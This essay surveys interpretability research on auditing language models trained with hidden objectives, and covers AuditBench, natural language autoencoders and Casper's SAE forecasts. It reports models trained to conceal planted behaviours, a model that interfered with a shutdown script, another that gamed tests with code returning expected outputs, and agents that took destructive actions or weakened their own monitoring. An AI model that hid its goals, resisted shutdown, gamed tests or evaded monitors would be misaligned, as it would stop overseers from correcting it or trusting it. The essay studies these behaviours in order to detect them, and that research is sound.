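*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The resulting model's objective was harder to uncover than the original's. Anthropic's researchers had obtained information about reward-model biases in 1.2 percent of attempts by making the original model write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4 percent by making it continue a third-person account of an assistant's strange behaviour. Both methods almost never worked on the Llama model.

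The replication also corrected a weakness in the SAE evidence. In the original game, the SAE's training data had included the planted documents, so it could have learned a latent for them. The replication used an existing SAE from Goodfire that had not been trained on the documents. The researchers added up each latent's activity at the point where the model begins its answers, and inspected the 20 with the highest totals. One was active both on the planted documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by quoting a country's population, adding needless decimal places or recommending a film.

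An auditor would hope to find a latent that connects such unrelated habits, but this one would have been easy to overlook because in the original Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. Machine learning is only one of its several subjects. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that did not know the secret.

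### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A test with one planted objective cannot show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

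The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They also trained the model not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. The weaker method showed the model only answers that hid the behaviour, while the stronger one also penalised answers that revealed it.

An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as the auditor. In the basic condition it could only chat with the model and set the model's instructions. In each of the other conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool. The difference in success rate between a tool and chat alone measures what the tool adds.

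| Extra tool | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Continuing a prewritten start to an answer, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

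The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only the model's input and output text. They did best because the helper generated up to 100 varied prompts and ran them all. Without the helper, the agent often ignored a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs where it had a tool for making the model continue raw text, the agent never used it.

White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped mainly on the easiest models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9 percent, against 40.2 percent for chat alone. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on models trained on conversations. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

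SAEs did help in one case, where the model expressed scepticism towards AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On an easy version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose latents for AI governance and criticism of government gave it a lead. But activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, raised the figure to 14, and two of the black-box tools each raised it to 15.

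A useful latent did not always lead the agent to the model's secret. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test results. The agent saw an SAE latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the secret, but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

AuditBench's comparison is broader than the original game, but it used SAEs in a limited way. The SAE tool returned the latents for 50 fixed, generic prompts. The agent could not run it on a suspicious answer it chose, though it could steer the helper model towards a suspicion. Anthropic's best argument for SAEs, the omelette example, was for examining a suspicious answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planting one narrow behaviour may make a model easier to audit than one with naturally arising faults, and add that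 further work on the tools could probably improve the agent's performance. AuditBench is therefore strong evidence against simply giving an agent an SAE, but weaker evidence about what a skilled investigator could do with one.

### Turning activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Like an SAE, an NLA reconstructs activations, but it does so from a passage of ordinary text instead of a dictionary of features.

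An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the same reconstruction error as in an SAE. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to small errors.

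This formula does not require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model, and they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from readable text. An NLA typically explains 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations after the initial training on summaries, and 60 to 80 percent after full training.

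To check that the descriptions reflect something the model uses, the researchers took a description that mentioned a rabbit, written as Claude Opus 4.6 finished the first line of a couplet about a carrot. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed the other rhyme words to match. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house".

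Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also revisits the audit of the model that pleased reward models, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Earlier AI auditors had succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents and failed with one trained on other text. In the new test, both the NLA and the SAE were trained only on generic text. The paper reports that auditors without access to the training data found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 percent of runs with an NLA and in less than 3 percent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

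In a typical success, the auditor got the model to show a quirk, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read the NLA's descriptions of the activations. Some of these described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE revealed latents for individual quirks but not for the idea that connected them.

This is a clear improvement on the baselines, in the condition where the human team without data had failed. But knowing the answer gave the researchers some help, because they trained both tools on the layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about specific biases but not about reward models. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule that gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change seems reasonable, since such evidence can be as good as a training document, but it favours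 tools of this kind.

Adding an NLA still raised auditors' success rate when they could search all of the training data. When they could search only the part that contained the planted documents, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition.

The main limitation of NLAs is that their descriptions sometimes contain made-up claims. Researchers can catch a reference to a phrase that isn't in the text by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and try to confirm findings by other means. NLAs also take about 500 tokens to describe each activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

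Whether this answers Casper's question depends on how strictly one reads "mechanistic". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a black box. It describes what an activation contains without showing how the model computed it, and nobody can tell which part of the activation produced which words. NLAs still have a better claim to tier 4 than representation finetuning had, because the auditor succeeds by reading something about the model's internals and acting on it, but the audit concerned a planted objective, which keeps it in tier 3. NLAs support the broader hope that looking inside a model can reveal what its behaviour does not, but they don't support dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs and Casper's forecasts, because the SAE failed the same test.

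### Audits before release

Anthropic also uses interpretability on models it is preparing to release, where the faults are real. It describes some of this work in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that developers publish with new models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with activation oracles, SAE latents and attribution graphs, which estimate how much each latent contributes to an output.

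The best case for tier 4 comes from that audit. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model began its answer. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. Nobody had planted this fault or chosen it to suit the tool. But someone without the NLA descriptions might have seen the Russian answers and searched the training data for the same mismatch, and the researchers did not compare the two approaches.

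SAEs provided secondary evidence in another investigation. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a rigged calculator that returned 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this explanation, showing that a latent for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

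SAEs have an advantage over NLAs for monitoring at scale because they take less compute to run. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic automatically flagged training transcripts in which latents were unusually active. The flagged transcripts included manipulation, attempts to get round security, and rule-breaking during which a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The obvious baseline is a language model that reads the same transcripts. To reach tier 4, the SAE would have to catch cases that the language model misses, or catch the same cases with less compute.

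Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without saying so, since it might behave differently outside the test. It found such signs in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. When researchers made test prompts more realistic, the measured rate fell or stayed the same. This is good evidence that the NLA detects something real, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe or a direct follow-up question might also work. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model stated openly.

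Tier 5, a net benefit to safety, is harder to establish. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware, while taking these actions, that they are transgressive. This helps with diagnosis because it counts against the explanation that the model fails to recognise the problem, but the behaviour remained. Tracing the language errors to their source helps to make a better product as much as a safer one. Anthropic has released its NLA code and trained NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can test the method, but they cannot use these to repeat its audits of Claude.

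## How the forecasts came out

Casper made two lists of forecasts. The first, from 5 May 2024, had ten items about Anthropic's next SAE paper. That paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out sixteen days later. The verdicts below are Casper's own, from *EIS XIII*.

| What the paper would do | Probability (%) | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people check whether latents look meaningful | 99 | Yes |
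| Steer with latents chosen because they look meaningful | 95 | Yes |
| Give a cherry-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80 | Yes |
| Finetune a model through its latents and beat methods such as LoRA | 20 | No |
| Show "passive scoping" | 20 | No |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that appears in the SAE's training data | 25 | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that does not appear there | 5 | No |
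| Detect anomalies without having seen examples | 15 | No |
| Do latent adversarial training on the SAE's latents | 10 | No |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model | 5 | No |

Passive scoping means running a model with an SAE in place, in the hope that the model loses any ability that never appeared in the SAE's training data. Arbitrary edits are edits chosen without first looking at the latents. Casper suggested randomly sampling them from an existing paper on model editing.

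Casper scored the paper by giving it 1 − p points for each item it achieved and −p for each item it did not, where p is the forecast probability. The rule subtracts p either way, so the score is the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities:

3 − 3.74 = −0.74

This score grades the paper against Casper's expectations. It is a poor measure of Casper's skill, since any paper would score well against a forecaster who gave every item a probability of zero. The Brier score, the usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy, is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Casper's Brier score was 0.02, where 0 is perfect and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25.

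The first three items made that easier, because earlier papers had already done all of them. Casper's probabilities for the other seven add up to 1, so Casper expected one success and got none. If the seven were independent, the chance of no successes was about a third. Casper was right to conclude that the paper "underperformed expectations", but a shortfall of one success was unremarkable given those probabilities.

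The October list covered the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. It left out the easy items and counted only results that were competitive with baselines.

| What the next paper would do | October (%) | Closest forecast in May (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that appears in the SAE's training data | 60 | 25 |
| Find new attacks on the model through its inputs | 20 | None |
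| Detect anomalies | 20 | 15 |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that does not appear in the SAE's training data | 15 | 5 |
| Finetune a model through sparse changes to its latents | 15 | 20 |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model | 15 | 5 |
| Do latent adversarial attacks or training on the latents | 10 | 10 |
| Make the model robust against harmful behaviours absent from the SAE's training data | 10 | 20 |

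These probabilities add up to 1.65, so a paper with no successes scores −1.65, a paper with one scores −0.65, and a paper with two scores +0.35. If the items were independent, Casper's probabilities would imply about a 52 percent chance of at least two successes and a 13 percent chance of none. These figures are rough because, as Casper acknowledged, the items were not independent.

Most of the new optimism is in the first row. Casper had been impressed by SHIFT and inferred that Nanda's team at DeepMind was already working on practical applications. Casper also thought all eight achievements were possible, with some doubt about arbitrary edits.

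### The trouble with "the next paper"

In the comments, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to the condition. He said that if DeepMind's team got a good result on any one of the eight items, it would probably write a paper about that result alone. The team might also publish basic science, a negative result, an application not on the list, or an application without baselines. Shah therefore thought the probabilities should add up to well under 100 percent, at least for DeepMind, and he recommended forecasts with dates.

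Casper replied that 165 percent meant expecting an average of 1.65 achievements from the next paper, which did not seem crazy. But Casper agreed that Shah had a point, and promised not to complain too much if the next paper did only one thing really well. Another commenter defended the odds, saying Casper obviously meant the next *big* paper, which would not be a negative result.

Later results favoured Shah. DeepMind's most prominent SAE publication in the following months was the negative result of March 2025, which would score −1.65. A study by Kantamneni and colleagues, published a month earlier with two members of DeepMind's team as co-authors, would get the same score. Neither paper attempted most of the tasks on the list. A paper can score −1.65 because SAEs failed at eight tasks or because the researchers were studying something else, and the scoring rule doesn't distinguish the two.

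### The eight forecasts against later evidence

Casper returned to the subject in 2025 with *EIS XV: A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*. The new evidence was Anthropic's auditing game, in which the best-performing team used an SAE to trace a model's hidden objective to documents in its training data.

The audit is most directly relevant to the 60 percent forecast, which covered both finding a harmful behaviour and fixing it, but the teams only had to find it. In a comment that seems to address this difference, Casper assumed that the latents could also be used for steering and that identifying the problem was "80% of the challenge". Casper added that in real life developers could probably deal with such a problem through more adversarial finetuning.

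The auditing paper scores −0.65 if it gets credit for this item, but that credit is hard to justify under the forecast's wording. The SAE had to match baselines that included finetuning, and nobody compared the two as ways of fixing the model. For the finding half of the item, semantic search located the same documents as the SAE.

Farrell and colleagues ran the best independent test of the fixing half. They tried to remove a model's knowledge about biological weapons, and the SAE did more damage to unrelated subjects than the finetuning method did. Nanda thinks the baselines in this area are weak too. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he said unlearning should be renamed "knowledge suppression", because current methods mostly add something that drowns out the knowledge without removing it. Anyone with full control of the model can undo the suppression fairly easily.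 An SAE could therefore match the best unlearning method and still not make it safe to release a model's weights.

Casper gave a much lower chance, 15 percent, to fixing a harmful behaviour that was absent from the SAE's training data. The later audits support that caution. AI auditors failed when their SAE had not been trained on the planted documents. In the replication on Llama, researchers found a relevant latent in such an SAE, but they already knew the secret.

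For arbitrary edits, the closest test is AxBench, where SAE steering did much worse than prompting and finetuning, though many of the concepts came from SAE labels and so were not arbitrary. A test like the one Casper proposed would edit a model's factual knowledge. Existing methods for this also have faults, so an SAE would not need to be perfect to compete with them. Nanda described one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome so thoroughly that it gave train directions to Rome. But if a user said "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer Rome. The edit had added the new fact very strongly without removing the old one.

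One study, by Jørgensen and Hansen, came close to fulfilling the forecast about finetuning through latents. Steering with well-matched latents nearly reached LoRA's benchmark scores on several forums. But they set the strength of individual latents, while Casper meant training a sparse set of changes to them. Casper noted in May that even a success would be better finetuning, not interpretability.

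Anomaly detection would work by flagging inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly or that activate an unusual number of latents. A jailbreak, for example, might do either if the SAE was trained on ordinary conversations. A fair test would compare the SAE with standard statistical methods, and Casper had earlier also asked for a comparison with a non-sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's related practice of flagging training transcripts with unusually active latents shows that developers find these signals worth checking, but it does not include such a comparison.

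Robustness is a version of passive scoping, in which the model would run on the SAE's reconstructions and lose anything the dictionary could not express. But any form of compression might do the same. Distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first on chosen data, may also leave out whatever that data doesn't cover. The SAE would have to remove more harmful behaviour, or preserve more useful behaviour, than these simpler methods. The two remaining forecasts, on attacks, would similarly require SAEs to match established ways of finding a model's weaknesses and training it to resist them.

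### Two prediction markets

After *EIS XIII*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz opened a market titled *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Participants bet on whether, by 26 May 2025, researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the original ten items on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Unlike Casper's own forecasts, the market had a deadline and counted work by anyone.

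In one snapshot of the market, traders put the chance of a YES at 16 percent. The market resolved NO on 2 June 2025, after Mowshowitz presumed that the answer was no and gave people time to argue otherwise. This is weak evidence about SAEs because the bar for a YES was high. Anthropic had already achieved three items, so a YES required five of the remaining seven, and Casper had given each of those 25 percent or less. The market would still have resolved NO after four new successes, which would have been a remarkable year for the field.

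Nanda's question was much easier to satisfy. It asked whether SAEs or another form of dictionary learning would beat the baselines on a downstream task within a year. The probability of yes was 63 percent when Casper wrote the October post, which he called surprisingly low, and he advised betting on yes. It is unclear how the question resolved.

There were at least two candidates for a YES. One was the system that stopped a model from using regular expressions, which beat probes but had not been compared with simply rejecting bad outputs. The other was the study of news headlines, where an SAE generated better hypotheses than rival methods. The headline study is the stronger candidate because predicting what readers click on has nothing to do with interpretability. A person could reasonably answer yes to Nanda's question because of this study and still mark all eight of Casper's forecasts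 as failures, since the wording of those forecasts doesn't cover finding patterns in a collection of texts.

### Is beating a baseline the right test?

All these forecasts assume that interpretability should be judged by how well it works on practical tasks. Researchers who accept this have different reasons. Marks, for example, values such tasks mainly as a check on whether an insight is real.

One of Marks's examples is the saliency map, a picture that is supposed to show which parts of an image a neural network relied on. The maps looked convincing until researchers applied the technique to a network with random weights and got equally convincing pictures. The technique may have been doing little more than tracing edges. An insight can also be true but unimportant. Neuroscientists have learned a great deal about the brain, but as far as Marks knows, nobody has used that knowledge to make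 a truth serum that works better than alcohol. Solving a problem that nobody else can solve is evidence that an insight is both true and important.

A toy problem is enough for this purpose. Marks asks for a "fair fight", in which every method works under the same restrictions, and does not require a "no holds barred" contest, in which a rival may collect better data. SHIFT was meant to win the first kind and would certainly have lost the second, since anyone could get better data by writing biographies of female professors and male nurses. Casper's fourth tier is closer to the second kind, because an engineer with a biased classifier can collect more data and, if that works, has no reason to care whether the comparison was fair.

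Nanda's reasons are more practical. According to Wiblin, Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely but now thinks this vision is "probably dead", because the technical obstacles are too great to overcome before companies deploy systems as capable as people. Nanda still expects interpretability to help as one imperfect safeguard among several. Nanda's research rule is to start with the simplest technique and use a more elaborate one only if that fails.

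DeepMind's team followed this rule when a model appeared to resist being shut down. The model was working through maths problems when it learned that a shutdown was coming, and it interfered with the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task, the resistance fell to zero. The project ended before the team needed more sophisticated interpretability methods, and Nanda called the result "slightly embarrassing" for those methods.

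A practical researcher who tries simple methods first will rarely produce a success for SAEs, because those methods solve the easy problems. This is a sensible way to do safety research, but it means SAEs are tried only on problems where everything else has failed and the right answer may be unknown.

*Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* argues that interpretability should concentrate on problems that are not behavioural, because ordinary machine learning is already a way to enforce behavioural properties, meaning those that one can define by a model's inputs and outputs. On this view, several of Casper's forecasts gave the baselines an advantage, since fixing a harmful behaviour and editing a model are behavioural tasks, which finetuning was designed for. The argument has some force, but if nobody can define success by what the model does, researchers need another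 way to tell whether their interpretation is correct. Planted objectives are so far the main one.

Leo Gao defends a more ambitious aim, to understand neural networks fully from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, written partly in reply to Nanda and Gao, sides with neither. It agrees with Gao that networks build complex computations out of simpler parts, which a narrow focus on safety tasks tends to neglect, but calls the ambitious approach "very indirect and potentially impossible".

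Its alternative is to train an AI assistant to do the interpreting. In one version, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. Users can then ask the decoder questions. The aim is similar to that of natural language autoencoders, but the training rewards correct predictions about behaviour, which researchers can check, rather than accurate reconstruction of activations.

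The post also offers a different reason for using sparse features: people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses probes on SAE latents for much the same reason, to monitor an AI agent's decisions about using tools. In a preliminary comparison on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, probes on the raw activations did better on every measure of prediction. The researchers still kept the SAE because they wanted a monitor that would help people in fields such as finance work out why something went wrong.

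This may well be a good tradeoff. But the claim that latents are easy to inspect is also a practical one, and someone could test it by giving investigators the same failures with and without the latents and comparing how often they find the cause. AuditBench ran a similar test with an AI investigator, and SAEs helped little.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) gives the broadest defence of interpretability as science. He compares AI researchers who see no need for theory to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind. He also disputes the claim that the field has produced no improvements. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of explaining an image classifier to build a better one. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs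 for another type of model.

These are real successes, although for some of them, as with representation finetuning, it is unclear how much the understanding contributed. Most of them also improve capabilities, which is the worry behind Casper's fifth tier.

Potts's view on safety is close to Casper's. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it through further training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a latent. "I still don't have a success story to point to here", Potts writes. Potts thinks someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour for now and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. Potts also advises the field to diversify away from AI safety. This advice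 is a coherent answer to the skeptics, but it gives up Casper's original reason for demanding practical results.

### Casper's later views

Casper's own attention moved towards the fifth tier. In March 2025 Casper published *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. In the discussion of that post, Casper said that the leading companies' focus on alignment was out of proportion to its usefulness, that developers were more likely than not already good enough at aligning models, and that further progress would speed up AI development and make misuse a more pressing danger. Casper named interpretability as one of the areas where most people act as though solving the technical problem would be enough.

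Other researchers disputed this. One commenter replied that people who work on alignment do not generally believe a technical solution would be enough, but that without one, developers will eventually build powerful systems that do not care whether humans live. Casper's position also looks harder to defend after incidents in 2026 in which agents from leading companies worked around restrictions and weakened their own monitoring.

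Casper is now an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, Casper's work focuses on AI safeguards, incidents and governance.
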